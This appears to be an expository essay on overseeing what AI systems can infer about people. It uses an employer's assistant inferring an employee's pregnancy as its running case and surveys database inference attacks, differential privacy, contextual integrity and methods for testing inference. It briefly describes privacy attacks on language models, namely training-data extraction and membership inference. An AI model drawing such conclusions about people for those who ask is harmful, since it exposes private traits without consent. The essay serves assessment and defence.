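# Overseeing what AI systems can infer, not only what data they can access

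## What inference capability is and why access rules do not control it

In privacy, inference means drawing a conclusion about a person that the data do not state. (AI engineers also use the word for running a trained model, which is unrelated.) Most privacy and security rules govern who may collect, hold or open which records. Access control means these rules and the mechanisms that enforce them. An AI system can comply with all of them and still infer someone's illness or political views, or the name behind an anonymous account.

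Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant with access to calendars, messages and expense claims. The employer holds this data lawfully and has told staff that the assistant reads it. One employee has blocked out a Thursday morning every four weeks as "appointment". She has asked a colleague to take over a long-haul trip in May and told another that she has gone off coffee. A taxi receipt among her expense claims shows a pick-up outside a hospital. No record mentions a pregnancy, but if a manager asks the assistant who might be away for a long stretch this autumn, it could list her first.

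Permissions can make such an assistant much safer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes strict permission checks when a company fine-tunes a model on internal documents and when the assistant fetches documents to answer a question. These checks would keep the assistant from leaking the payroll file to a clerk. But they would not stop it from inferring the pregnancy, because the manager may open every record involved and there is no record of the pregnancy itself to restrict.

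Inference capability is what a system can correctly conclude about people from given data, with given tools and a given budget. An assistant that sees only the calendar may miss a conclusion that it could reach quickly if it could also look up the taxi's pick-up address on the web. A system with the budget to go through every employee's messages will find cases that nobody thought to look for. Only correct conclusions count, so an assistant that flags every woman with a regular appointment has very little capability, though it could still do harm. If the employer replaces the model behind its assistant with a stronger one, the permissions table stays the same, but what the assistant can conclude from the same records may change a lot.

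### Attributes, identities and links

The pregnancy is an example of attribute inference, which means working out a person's trait, such as health, income or religion, from data that do not state it. Deanonymisation means finding the real identity behind data or an account with no name attached. The same assistant might work out which employee wrote an unsigned complaint in the staff survey. Linkage means establishing that two records or accounts belong to the same person. For example, the assistant could conclude that one person wrote two unsigned complaints without anyone learning that person's name.

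In practice, linking records tends to lead to identifying people, and then to learning private facts about them. Cynthia Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* recounts a case from Massachusetts, where "anonymised" medical data from a state insurance commission still included each patient's birth date, sex and zip code. Latanya Sweeney matched the data against voter registration records and identified the medical records of the state's governor.

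Sweeney needed matching columns, but language models can work from ordinary prose. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites experiments in which they inferred personal attributes from users' writing and identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts.

Finding a scattered fact differs slightly from inferring one. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks beyond memorisation, describe a ChatGPT research tool that found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The find matters because pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions, but the tool did not infer the name, which somebody had written down. Mireshghallah and Li class such cases as aggregation and reserve the term inference for conclusions that no source states. The two are hard to separate in practice because a system reasons from the facts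 it has gathered from many places.

### Memorised data and membership tests

Much of the technical literature on privacy and language models concerns memorisation rather than inference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific training examples or rare sequences. An attacker exploits it by data extraction, prompting the model until it emits, say, an email address from its training data. Inference, as the paper defines it, does not require such memorisation, because the model derives a sensitive attribute from the text it is given.

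"Membership inference" is the narrower task of determining whether a particular record, which the attacker already has, was in a particular dataset. In one method that Makhlouf and colleagues tested, the attacker splits a document in two, submits the first part to the system as a question and measures how closely the answer resembles the document. A close match suggests that the document is in the database from which the system draws its answers. The manager in the pregnancy case, by contrast, has plenty of records but does not know about the pregnancy.

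The remedies differ as well. Makhlouf and colleagues found that data extraction gets easier as models grow and as personal details recur in the training data, so they advise developers to cut the repetition. That advice is sensible, but it would not help the employee, because her pregnancy was never in any training set.

Researchers have studied the stored-data problem far more than the inference problem. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92 per cent dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection of users' conversations. Attribute inference, aggregation and leaks through AI agents together made up the remaining 8 per cent or less. Mireshghallah and Li also claim that these neglected risks are the more pressing ones, but that claim needs other evidence, because a count of papers measures research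 effort rather than harm. Given the imbalance, an assessor should probably expect methods for testing what a model has memorised to be better developed than methods for testing what it can infer.

### How privacy rules came to centre on records

The law has a similar but older tilt. Its main source is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Some members at first expected technology, "particularly access-control devices", to prevent most of the problems. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee settled on a legal code instead. The code would ban secret record systems. It would let people find out what a record holds about them and how an organisation uses it, correct it, and stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Record-keepers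 would have to make sure that the data were reliable and guard against misuse. The detailed requirements added a yearly public notice and the removal of outdated data.

These became the fair information principles. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, trace them through the guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1980 and amended in 2013 to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. They also point out that the drafters assumed the state has legitimate reasons to collect data about its citizens, so the debate was always about how to collect and keep data fairly, and that later versions extended this assumption to private companies.

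The committee tied privacy to the disclosure and use of "identifiable information about him in a record", and each principle reflects that wording. Notice works only if people who know which data an organisation holds also know roughly what it knows about them. The employer could fill in the 1973 notice truthfully, listing calendars, messages and expense claims, and the employee still would not learn what it had inferred about her. Consent works only if she can judge the consequences when she hands over her data. She shared her calendar so that colleagues could book meetings. To give real consent to what followed, she would have had to foresee what a monthly appointment, a taxi receipt and a remark about coffee would reveal together.

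Rights of access, correction and deletion assume that there is an item to look up. The employee can ask for her file, and she will get back her own calendar, messages and claims, all of them accurate. If she has the taxi receipt deleted, the remaining records still support the same conclusion. That conclusion may exist only for the few seconds in which the assistant answers the manager. Ogbogu (2026), in the student essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that these rights fail because a model spreads information across its internal parameters, where nobody can find it and cleanly remove it. That is a fair point about what a model learned in training. The employee's problem is harder in one respect because the assistant reads her records afresh each time, so even perfect deletion from the model would not help her.

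The principle of stated purpose comes closest to covering inference, because it limits use as well as access. The committee wanted to bar any use outside a system's stated purposes as the individual would reasonably understand them, and inferring from a calendar that someone is pregnant looks very much like such a use. People who talk to AI systems seem to reason this way too. In the user study *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants generally resisted inferences that an assistant drew from content they had shared to get a task done. They considered whether the inference respected the purpose for which they had shared the data, not just whether the assistant had access to it. But the principle is hard to apply, because a stated purpose such as "workforce planning" covers a great deal, and an employer that does not know what its assistant can conclude cannot check those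 conclusions against any purpose.

The 1973 committee worried about organisations assembling dossiers from fragments in scattered files. It proposed restricting the use of the Social Security number, the obvious key for joining those files, and reassured readers that joining them was "a more difficult technical feat than most laymen realize". The Information Infrastructure Task Force (1995), a US government body revising the committee's principles, remarked that they came from an era when paper records were the norm. That is slightly unfair, because the committee's whole subject was computers. But the systems it considered stored records, retrieved them and matched them by number, so a rule about records was reasonable for them.

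### Inference control in databases

Meanwhile, computer scientists were running into the limits of access control in statistical databases. Census offices and hospitals wanted to let people query a database for totals and averages without exposing anyone in it. In 1983 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, and her co-author Schlorer gave this difficulty its usual name, "the inference problem", in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a survey of possible defences. They illustrate it with a department that has one female professor. Anyone who sees the published salary totals for all the professors and for the men can work out hers.

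A payroll system that answers only with totals can also reveal one person's salary. A user asks what the ten people in a team earn together and gets 500,000. The user then asks about the nine who have been there for more than a year and gets 448,000, so the tenth person earns 52,000. The rules allow both questions, and would still allow them if the system refused totals for groups smaller than five.

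500,000 − 448,000 = 52,000

The newcomer earns 52,000. At no point did the user open a record that was off limits.

A better permission system can't catch this, because whether an answer is safe to give depends on the answers the user already has. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) made this argument in *Secure Databases*. They noted that an operating system can break a complicated request into single accesses and rule on each one separately, but a database cannot. They described two sets: the things a user knows and the things the user must not know. Every answer enlarges the first set, and security fails once the two overlap. Ordinary access control does not track the first set, and they concluded that it was unsuited to the problem.

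A user may also draw on knowledge from outside the database. Their example has nine political donors, three from each of three industries, and a system that releases only group totals. Suppose a user knows that a steel company in the Northeast gave $60,000. The Northeast total is $90,000, so the other two donors there, both sugar companies, gave $30,000 between them. The sugar total is $120,000, so the third sugar company gave $90,000. With all twelve available totals, a user can recover every donation without any outside knowledge. A language model supplies a large amount of outside knowledge, including how often pregnant women see a doctor and what they tend to stop drinking.

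Refusing to answer questions about small groups fails to protect individuals in almost all databases, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* in 1979. In their example, a college database of twelve people refuses any query covering fewer than two of them or more than ten. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database won't answer a direct question about that group. A user can instead ask for the combined salary of all five women, which is $90,000, and then of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The paper calls the padding that makes such questions answerable a "tracker", and shows that almost all databases have a general one, which works on anybody and requires no prior knowledge about anyone in the data. Even size limits strict enough to make a database useless for statistics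 would not protect the people in it.

Database researchers therefore added inference controls to access control. Denning and Schlorer divide these into controls that restrict which questions a user may ask and controls that add random noise to the data or the answers. They judge each by its security, its cost and the amount of useful information it destroys. Both kinds have drawbacks. One proposal was to record everyone's questions and refuse any that would complete a disclosure, but Dwork explains that this is computationally infeasible in general and that a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Simple noise fails when a user asks the same question many times and averages the answers. Statistical agencies drew the same distinction between controlling access and controlling inference. *A Database System Prototype for Remote Access to Information* describes passwords and classification schemes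 as controlling direct access to data but not the analysis people do with it.

This work only partly applies to the employer's assistant. The classic attacks are arithmetic, so a researcher can prove which salaries a given set of totals will reveal. Nobody can list everything a language model might conclude from a year of office messages, and most of its conclusions will be probable rather than certain. (Denning and Schlorer did allow for "approximate" disclosure as well as exact.) An assessor therefore has to test the assistant to find out what it can infer, whereas database researchers could sometimes work this out on paper. But the most important database result, that a system can pass every permission check and still disclose the protected fact, does not depend on arithmetic. Dwork gives an example in which two large counts of people with the sickle cell trait, one of which leaves out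 Mr X, together reveal whether he has it. She observes that this breach happens because the database works correctly.

### What differential privacy promises

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork shows why no useful database can meet that standard. Suppose Alan Turing's height is sensitive, and someone knows only that he is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals his height. This happens even if Turing is not in the database, so removing his record would not protect him.

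*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) retells the story with higher stakes. A medical study establishes that smoking causes cancer, and Mary, who smokes, sees her insurance premiums go up. They go up whether or not she took part in the study, because the increase results from the finding and the fact that she smokes. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit. To stop anyone from learning anything about Mary from the study, a rule would have to prohibit the study itself.

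Differential privacy settles for a promise that one can keep: taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to you. Formally, take two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a single extra person's row. A randomised procedure K, which answers questions about the data, gives ε-differential privacy if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

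The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the guarantee is. With ε at 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an output that had a 20 per cent chance of appearing without Mary's data has at most about a 22 per cent chance with them. This holds whatever else an attacker knows, so outside knowledge does not defeat the guarantee as it defeated earlier methods. The payroll trick also becomes less effective, because the noise in each total has to be large enough to hide any one salary. But privacy losses add up over repeated questions and over every database a person appears in. Dwork treats the right value of ε as a social question as well as a technical one.

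The promise covers harm that comes from being in the data, but not what others can work out about someone by combining a general truth with a few facts about them. The pregnancy case fits this almost exactly. The general truth is that certain patterns of appointments and habits go with pregnancy, and a model can learn this entirely from data about other people. A developer could train the model under strict differential privacy, with a guarantee for every patient and blogger in the training data, and the model would still be able to make the same inference about this employee.

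The employer also could not easily apply the technique to its own records, because the definition rules out anyone looking at raw data, which the assistant must do to perform its job. For example, the assistant could not use a calendar to book a meeting with someone if the calendar contained enough noise to hide her appointments.

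## Deciding which inferences are wrong to draw

An assistant with access to a year of an employee's calendars, messages and expense claims could work out that she supports Arsenal, cycles to work, is applying for other jobs or is pregnant. An assessor cannot test for every conclusion and has to decide which ones would be wrong to draw. A list of sensitive traits, such as the one in European law, is a place to start, but it is not enough because the same knowledge can be acceptable for one person to have and wrong for another. The employee's midwife and partner do not wrong her by knowing that she is pregnant, but whether her manager may know depends on how the manager found out and whether she was ready to tell.

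### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built a theory of privacy on this point. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she set out to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, which older theories handled badly. She argued that each social setting has its own norms about personal information, and that privacy is intact as long as people follow them. Some norms concern what it is appropriate to reveal. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who appropriately tells a doctor about her physical condition but not her salary. Other norms concern distribution, or where the information may go next. For example, the doctor may not pass the diagnosis on to the patient's employer.

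In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum described these norms with five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is and on what condition it is passed on. She calls the condition a "transmission principle". Examples include confidentiality, consent, need, compulsion, sale and reciprocity. The norms identify people by role, such as doctor, landlord or voter, because a tenant may owe her landlord, but not her neighbour, an account of her finances.

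A norm that leaves out a parameter is ambiguous. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which shares its title with the 2004 article, Nissenbaum (2025) cites the rule that an interviewer may not ask a job candidate's religion, although a priest may ask the same person the same question. She similarly objects to "notice and consent" because it reduces privacy to one parameter, the condition of transmission, and accepts only one value for it.

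To test a new practice, an assessor describes its information flows and compares them with the settled norms of the setting. Any departure counts as a violation at first, but the assessor can still approve the practice after weighing the harms, the effects on power and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. The 2010 book gives the example of doctors who must report certain diseases to public health officials, which departs from patient confidentiality but serves the aims of health care. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* adds a case that is common with new technology, in which no norm covers the flow. They call this a lacuna, and it also requires an evaluation. For example, workplaces have long had norms about what a colleague may repeat, but they have had little time to settle what an AI assistant may deduce from a calendar.

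In the glossary's version of the test, a flow that conforms to the relevant norms needs no further evaluation. That seems insufficient for a workplace, where the employer has a large part in setting the norms. If managers at a firm have always asked women about their plans for children, an assistant that infers the answer for those managers breaks no local norm. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, acknowledges the worry that practices may become entrenched because they suit the powerful. She also allows assessors to evaluate a practice directly, without first finding an older one to compare it with. Assessors of workplace software should do this freely.

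### A fact that nobody sent

The theory concerns flows of information, and an inference is not obviously a flow. The employee shared her calendar with colleagues, told one of them that she had gone off coffee and gave the taxi receipt to the finance team. Each of these flows was appropriate. Nobody told anyone that she was pregnant, so the employer could say that no flow of that information took place and no norm was broken.

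Nissenbaum's 2019 paper is largely about this defence. She imagines data as a food chain, in which people derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data, and borrows an old example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. Another guest then arrives, greets the priest warmly and reveals that he was that first person. Anyone who heard both remarks can work out who the murderer is, though neither remark is enough on its own. The modern case is the American retailer Target, which analysed its customers' purchases to identify which of them were pregnant. Customers accepted that Target knew about their purchases, but people were still shocked that it could learn this from them.

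Nissenbaum argues that a norm about pregnancy applies to information about pregnancy, however someone came by it. She describes a prevailing business view that a company allowed to hold a record of vitamin purchases may also hold whatever it deduces from them. She thinks common sense favors the reverse, that norms about pregnancy should restrict the use of data about vitamins. In her view, neither rule holds automatically. Whether a fact can be derived has no bearing on whether a particular recipient may have it. If Facebook may know a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, that restriction still applies when Facebook can infer the orientation from a list of friends.

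Sometimes the raw data also deserve tighter rules because of what they reveal. She cites US Social Security numbers, which Americans treated casually until fraud became common, and records of who telephoned whom, which people wanted protected after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. She compares such data to the ingredients of a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend just because each ingredient is harmless. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring large buyers of ammonium nitrate to register.

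This is a good answer to the claim that harmless data can yield only harmless inferences, but it doesn't describe the flow of information as well. When Target computes a pregnancy score and keeps it, the recipient is clear enough, but there is no sender, and it is hard to say under what condition the information was passed on. Nissenbaum seems aware of this problem. She reports being "increasingly persuaded" by a colleague's proposal to add a sixth parameter for use, and describes a project to add the origin of information because its type may no longer be a reliable guide. The employer's assistant is an easier case. It gives the manager information when it answers the manager's question, so the theory applies in the ordinary way.

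Norms attach to things that people have names for, which creates two further problems for an assessor's list. First, an analysis can use invented groups, as when data brokers classify some Americans as "rural everlasting", their label for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Second, software can sort people by how they are likely to respond, without any label. If the manager asks the assistant to rank the team by "autumn availability", a score no workplace has a norm about, the pregnant employee may come last without the word "pregnancy" appearing anywhere.

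Raw sensor data have the opposite problem, because they mean too little on their own. Nissenbaum mentions a manufacturer of "smart" lighting and temperature controls who insisted that privacy could not be designed into the system, because it recorded only light, heat and movement. Someone could infer from those readings who was in which room. But people have no norms about motion readings as such, and a designer may not know what others will later be able to derive from them. An assessor who only checks whether each record is sensitive will therefore miss most of what matters. It is better to start with the conclusions that would matter to someone and then check whether the records support them.

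Consent does not solve this, because people cannot foresee what they are agreeing to reveal, just as the employee could not when she shared her calendar. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum wrote in 2014 about big data's "end run" around anonymity and consent. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, credits them with observing that clearly personal facts often follow from clearly non-personal ones.

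### The case for free inference

Mainz, a philosopher at Aarhus University, draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. He defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If an observer legitimately learns two facts, and a third fact about someone follows from them, the observer may infer the third even if that person would hate them to know it.

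In Mainz's main example, Smith tells his friend Tom that he is on dialysis at home. Tom is a doctor and knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys. Smith does not know this and would rather Tom did not either. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing, and it is hard to say what he has done wrong. In another example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck in detail. Tim, a data scientist, has trained a model on public data and found that owners of this truck mostly vote Republican. He runs the model on Jones, who keeps his politics private. Mainz thinks that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy either.

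Mainz supports the principle with an argument modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which any distribution is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. If Tom acquired each premise properly and reasoned correctly, then no step was wrong, and Mainz sees no other source of wrongdoing. He adds that having a thought does not seem to violate anyone's rights. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that looking at or listening to someone may violate his right to privacy, but that simply knowing something about him cannot. Finally, people infer things about one another all day, such as a friend's politics from the politics of her friends. If such inferences violated rights, nearly everybody would be violating them.

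The principle does not apply to conclusions drawn from stolen data. It also concerns only the right to privacy, so an inference that respects privacy may still lead to a wrong, for example when a campaign uses it to manipulate voters. In a footnote, Mainz considers a case in which Tom asks about the dialysis to learn about the kidneys, knowing that Smith does not see the connection and would object. He suggests that Tom might then have obtained his premises by deception, and the principle would not apply.

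Mainz mainly argues against the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson. In their 2019 paper on privacy rights and public information, they hold that a person gives up her right to privacy over a fact only if she means to make that fact public. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To encourage others to donate DNA for research, she posts her genetic code online under her name, not realising that a specialist can read the disorder from it. A researcher called Brian does so and goes to the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say that he violates her right to privacy, even though she chose to make the whole code public.

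Most readers will agree about Brian, but he both worked out the disorder and published it. Rumbold and Wilson accept that their view also condemns working it out. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set about deducing her condition from her anecdotes, knowing that she wanted it kept private, he would infringe her right even if he told no one. Mainz objects that if Tim already knows what pickup trucks predict, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from drawing the conclusion, then he apparently has some duty to look away when Jones drives home, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the engine. He might even have a duty not to take a logic course. Mainz also argues that people can give up rights unintentionally, because if consent is a kind of communication, someone can communicate it without meaning to.

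The objection about fingers in ears is strong against a duty on people, but I think it is much weaker against a duty on organisations that run software.

 

Tim cannot choose what occurs to him, but an employer can choose which questions its assistant will answer by changing a setting, without anyone having to cover their ears. The argument from freedom of thought is also weaker here. Mainz points out that in the pickup case the computer does the inferring, so no thought of Tim's is at issue. But running a program on a neighbour's data is an action, so it could violate rights.

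The argument from innocent steps also assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because it works only if inferring is itself an innocent step, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. The philosopher Lauritz Munch has argued that, as far as privacy goes, learning a fact by statistical inference is no different from learning it with an X-ray device. Mainz replies that the inference starts from legitimately obtained information, but this restates the principle, and he leaves a full answer for another occasion. It is also unclear whether information obtained legitimately for one purpose may be used for another. An accountant holds a client's receipts legitimately in order to prepare a tax return. If he combs through them to find out whether the client is having an affair, most clients would feel wronged. Mainz could reply that the accountant has betrayed a trust rather than violated a right to privacy,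 but that distinction matters little to an assessor who wants to know which conclusions to worry about.

### The doctor on the bus

Suppose a doctor on a bus notices that the man opposite has a slight tremor and moves stiffly, and she suspects Parkinson's disease. Under the Inference Principle, she has not violated his privacy. Rumbold and Wilson can agree, at least if she could not help noticing, because they accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Contextual integrity gives a similar result. Passengers expect other passengers to see them, and some of those passengers are doctors. The norms would apply if she told his employer.

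Now suppose the bus company runs software over its camera footage and flags signs of Parkinson's in a million passengers. For Mainz, the number makes no difference in principle. Discussing Facebook, which has inferred facts about people who never joined it, he says that drawing many inferences, or more accurate ones, doesn't affect whether each one violates a right. On his view, if the company obtained its footage legitimately, any wrong must lie in what it does with the results. Rumbold and Wilson would object to the analysis itself, because the company sets out to learn something that many passengers would clearly rather keep private.

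Contextual integrity best explains why the two cases feel different. *Trojan Horse*, a critique of the theory, grants that it could explain why people keep privacy interests even in public. On the bus, the recipient has changed from a fellow passenger to a company, and the type of information has changed from a man's appearance to an entry about his health. Reciprocity has also gone, because the man could see the doctor looking at him but cannot see who is watching the footage. Nissenbaum makes the same point about shopping, where ten strangers who each glance into a trolley on ten occasions are not equivalent to one party that records it every time.

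Scale also changes the consequences of mistakes. If the doctor on the bus is wrong, she has only had a mistaken thought. If the software wrongly flags one healthy passenger in a hundred, it puts nearly 10,000 healthy people on a list. Mainz assumes the inference is correct, and he doubts that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. Nissenbaum wants those who process data to answer for the harm their wrong predictions do to people. An assessor should follow Nissenbaum, because a false inference can still harm someone, as when a woman loses a promotion because she is wrongly thought to be pregnant.

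Ogbogu applies the 2004 norms to a real example in which a Reddit user complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the user was in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. Ogbogu argues that people who post on Reddit do not expect to disclose personal details to anyone capable of analysing their posts. That is probably true, but any reader from Melbourne would have made the same inference, and few people would accuse that reader of wrongdoing. Ogbogu's objection is more convincing against someone who runs the model over every post on the site and keeps the results.

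### The employer's assistant, parameter by parameter

News of a pregnancy spreads through a workplace in a fairly settled way. The table compares this with what happens when a manager asks the assistant who might be away in the autumn.

| Parameter | The usual route | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Sender | The employee herself | The assistant |
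| Recipient | The manager she decides to tell | Any manager who asks |
| Type of information | Pregnancy | Pregnancy, or a likely long absence |
| Condition | She picks the moment and expects discretion | She does not know and has not agreed |

Only the subject is clearly the same, so the answer is a violation on the face of it. The employer may still try to justify it. It gains a few months to arrange cover, which is a real benefit, particularly for a small team. The employee loses control over when she tells people, possibly before she has told her family, and interesting projects may go to someone else. The employer could also get most of the benefit by asking everyone to give notice of long absences when they are ready.

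Another reason not to draw the inference is that it undermines the purposes of the workplace. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear leaks will lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the point of medicine. Similarly, staff who learn what the assistant can infer from their calendars will stop entering real appointments, so colleagues won't be able to rely on the calendars to schedule meetings.

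The same inference can be acceptable or wrong depending on who receives it. Suppose the employee works with solvents, and the assistant notices the same signs and privately shows her the company's safety guidance for pregnancy. Some people would find this unnerving, and it would be painful for someone who had just miscarried. But only she receives the information, and it might protect her. Because the inference is the same in both cases, an entry that says only "pregnancy" is too coarse for an assessor's list.

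Mainz would judge the manager's question by how the employer got the records. The employer told staff what the assistant reads, so it seems to have obtained them legitimately, in which case the assistant may infer anything from them. If the manager then denied the employee a promotion, that would be a serious wrong, but the wrong would be discrimination, not the inference. Mainz's footnote about deception complicates this, because an employer that introduced the assistant "to help with scheduling" while planning to use it to spot pregnancies would have deceived its staff. On his own terms, then, testing the assistant can change what an employer owes its staff. An employer that had no idea what the assistant could infer would not have deceived anyone, but once it has tested the assistant and found out, it can hardly go on collecting calendars under the old description in good conscience.

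Rumbold and Wilson would say that having the assistant work out that the employee is pregnant infringes her right to privacy, even if the manager never reads the answer. She meant to reveal only when she was free for meetings, and employers know that many people keep an early pregnancy to themselves.

The theories disagree mainly about conclusions that reach nobody and affect nothing. This disagreement is philosophically interesting but rarely comes up in an assessment, where the conclusions that matter appear in an answer, a ranking or a decision. Someone who accepts the Inference Principle still has reason to find out whether the assistant can tell managers who is pregnant, because managers need to know this before they can discriminate.

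### A rule for choosing what to test

To decide which inferences to test for, an assessor can imagine that the recipient learned the conclusion by asking the person it concerns, or from someone that person had confided in. If that would break a norm of the setting, the assessor should test whether the system can reach the conclusion. If no norm covers the case, the assessor should run the test whenever the conclusion, right or wrong, could seriously harm someone.

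A manager may not ask an employee whether she is pregnant, so pregnancy belongs on the list of inferences to test for. So does the authorship of an unsigned complaint in the staff survey, because respondents were promised anonymity. A manager may ask who is double-booked on Tuesday, so nobody needs to test for that. Whether someone is applying for other jobs is less clear, because colleagues gossip about it and managers sometimes ask. It still belongs on the list, because an employee whom the assistant wrongly marks as about to leave could miss a pay rise. Testing whether the assistant guesses which football team someone supports is less urgent.

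Each entry should state all five parameters, as in "the assistant tells a line manager, on request and without the employee's knowledge, that she is probably pregnant". It should also cover proxies for the trait, because a test that only looks for the word "pregnant" would pass an assistant that puts every pregnant employee at the bottom of an availability ranking.

Assessors can use surveys to find out what the norms are. Nissenbaum's 2025 lecture describes surveys that fill a question template with different values and ask people to rate how acceptable each result is, from −100 to +100. One question is whether a professor may share a student's poor attendance record with the head of department without the student's consent. An employer could survey its staff about the assistant in the same format. It should give more weight to the answers of people whom an inference could harm, rather than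 rely on the average. Only a few employees are pregnant at any time, for example, and the majority might approve of an inference that would never be drawn about them.

### What contextual-integrity benchmarks leave out

Contextual integrity breaks a norm into five parts, so researchers can fairly easily turn it into test questions for language models. In the simplest design, they ask the model a question like the one about the professor and check whether its judgement agrees with people's. In a more realistic design, they give the model a file and a task. The file might state that an employee is twelve weeks pregnant and has not told her manager, and the task might be to write to the manager about the autumn rota. The model passes if its message leaves out the pregnancy.

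These benchmarks are useful because an assistant that reveals secrets is dangerous even if it is bad at inference. But they don't test inference, because the designer has already put the sensitive fact in the file. To test it, an assessor would have to delete the sentence about the pregnancy and leave only indirect clues, such as the taxi receipt. The grader would then have no stated secret to look for in the message. If it searched for a mention of pregnancy, it could give full marks to a model that wrote "she may be on leave from October".

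An assessor learns just as little from a model's judgement of norms. The model can correctly answer that an assistant should not reveal a pregnancy to a manager and then, when asked who is likely to be absent in autumn, list the pregnant employee first without connecting the two. A good score may also coincide with a growing ability to infer. If the employer switches to a stronger model, the new assistant could be better at withholding secrets in its files but also at inferring secrets the files don't contain.

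## Testing what a system can infer about a person

To test whether the employer's assistant can infer a pregnancy, an assessor takes records from people whose pregnancy status is already known, removes every passage that states it, and asks the assistant whether each person is pregnant. Researchers have run similar tests on Facebook likes, Reddit comments, photographs and chat histories. Many of the scores are high, but how much a score means depends heavily on how the researchers built the test.

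### Building a test

The assessor starts by turning each worrying inference into a question with a checkable answer. For example, the worry that an assistant will tell a line manager that an employee is probably pregnant becomes the question "Was this person pregnant on 1 March?" The assessor should also ask the assistant to rank employees by their likely availability in autumn and check where the pregnant employees are placed, because the ranking could reveal a pregnancy without mentioning it. Each trait needs its own score, because a system can be excellent at guessing where people live and poor at guessing what they earn.

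Next, the assessor chooses the data. The assistant should see what it would see in normal use, in this case calendars, messages and expense claims up to a certain date. That date should fall before the employee announces her pregnancy, because messages congratulating her would reveal it. The amount of data also matters, because a test on one month of records could miss a trait that takes a year of records to infer. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model guess people's traits from their ChatGPT histories. When it guessed correctly, it typically needed only the first 5 per cent of a person's messages for gender or country, but 70 per cent for age.

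The hardest part is getting true answers to check the system's guesses against. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 1,057 people donated their ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. This is the best method because the answers don't depend on the text. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues checked guesses about academics and doctoral students against their home pages. RedDust, a dataset described in *SPARC* (2026), labels more than 300,000 Reddit users from phrases in which they disclose the trait themselves. A researcher can also infer the answer from someone's posts, but then the score only measures agreement with the researcher, and a mistake made by both the researcher and the system counts as a success.

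An employer that wants to test whether its software can infer pregnancy cannot reasonably ask its staff who is pregnant. It could invite former employees who have had children to donate their old records, although those records also contain colleagues' messages, or it could create records for fictional employees. Either way, the test needs people who were not pregnant, including some who had regular hospital appointments for other reasons. Otherwise, an assistant that treats every medical appointment as a sign of pregnancy will appear accurate.

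The assessor then removes statements of the trait. Searching for "pregnant" and "maternity" would miss "there'll be three of us by Christmas", so a person or a second model has to read what remains. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, offer a useful check. Their system cites the posts behind each guess, typically about 3 per cent of what the person wrote. Deleting those posts lowered the success rate much more than deleting the same number at random. An assessor can read the cited records, and if one of them plainly states the trait, the answer has leaked into the test. If deleting them makes no difference, other records may contain the same clue, or the system may be relying on a stereotype.

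The assessor also has to decide whether the system can search the web, how many attempts it gets and how much it may spend. The assessor needs to test the employer's assistant with the tools it has now, and ideally again with any tools the employer might switch on next year.

Finally, the score needs a baseline. One option is the score from guessing without reading anything. Two-thirds of Zaman and Garimella's donors were men, so always answering "male" would have been right 66 per cent of the time. Going by their figures for each gender, the model was right about 76 per cent of the time, only about 10 percentage points better. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, run the same test with and without the sensitive records and subtract the second score from the first. For pregnancy, an assistant that always answers "no" would be right almost every time, because few employees are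 pregnant at once. The assessor should therefore report precision, here the share of people the assistant names as pregnant who really are, and recall, the share of pregnant employees it names.

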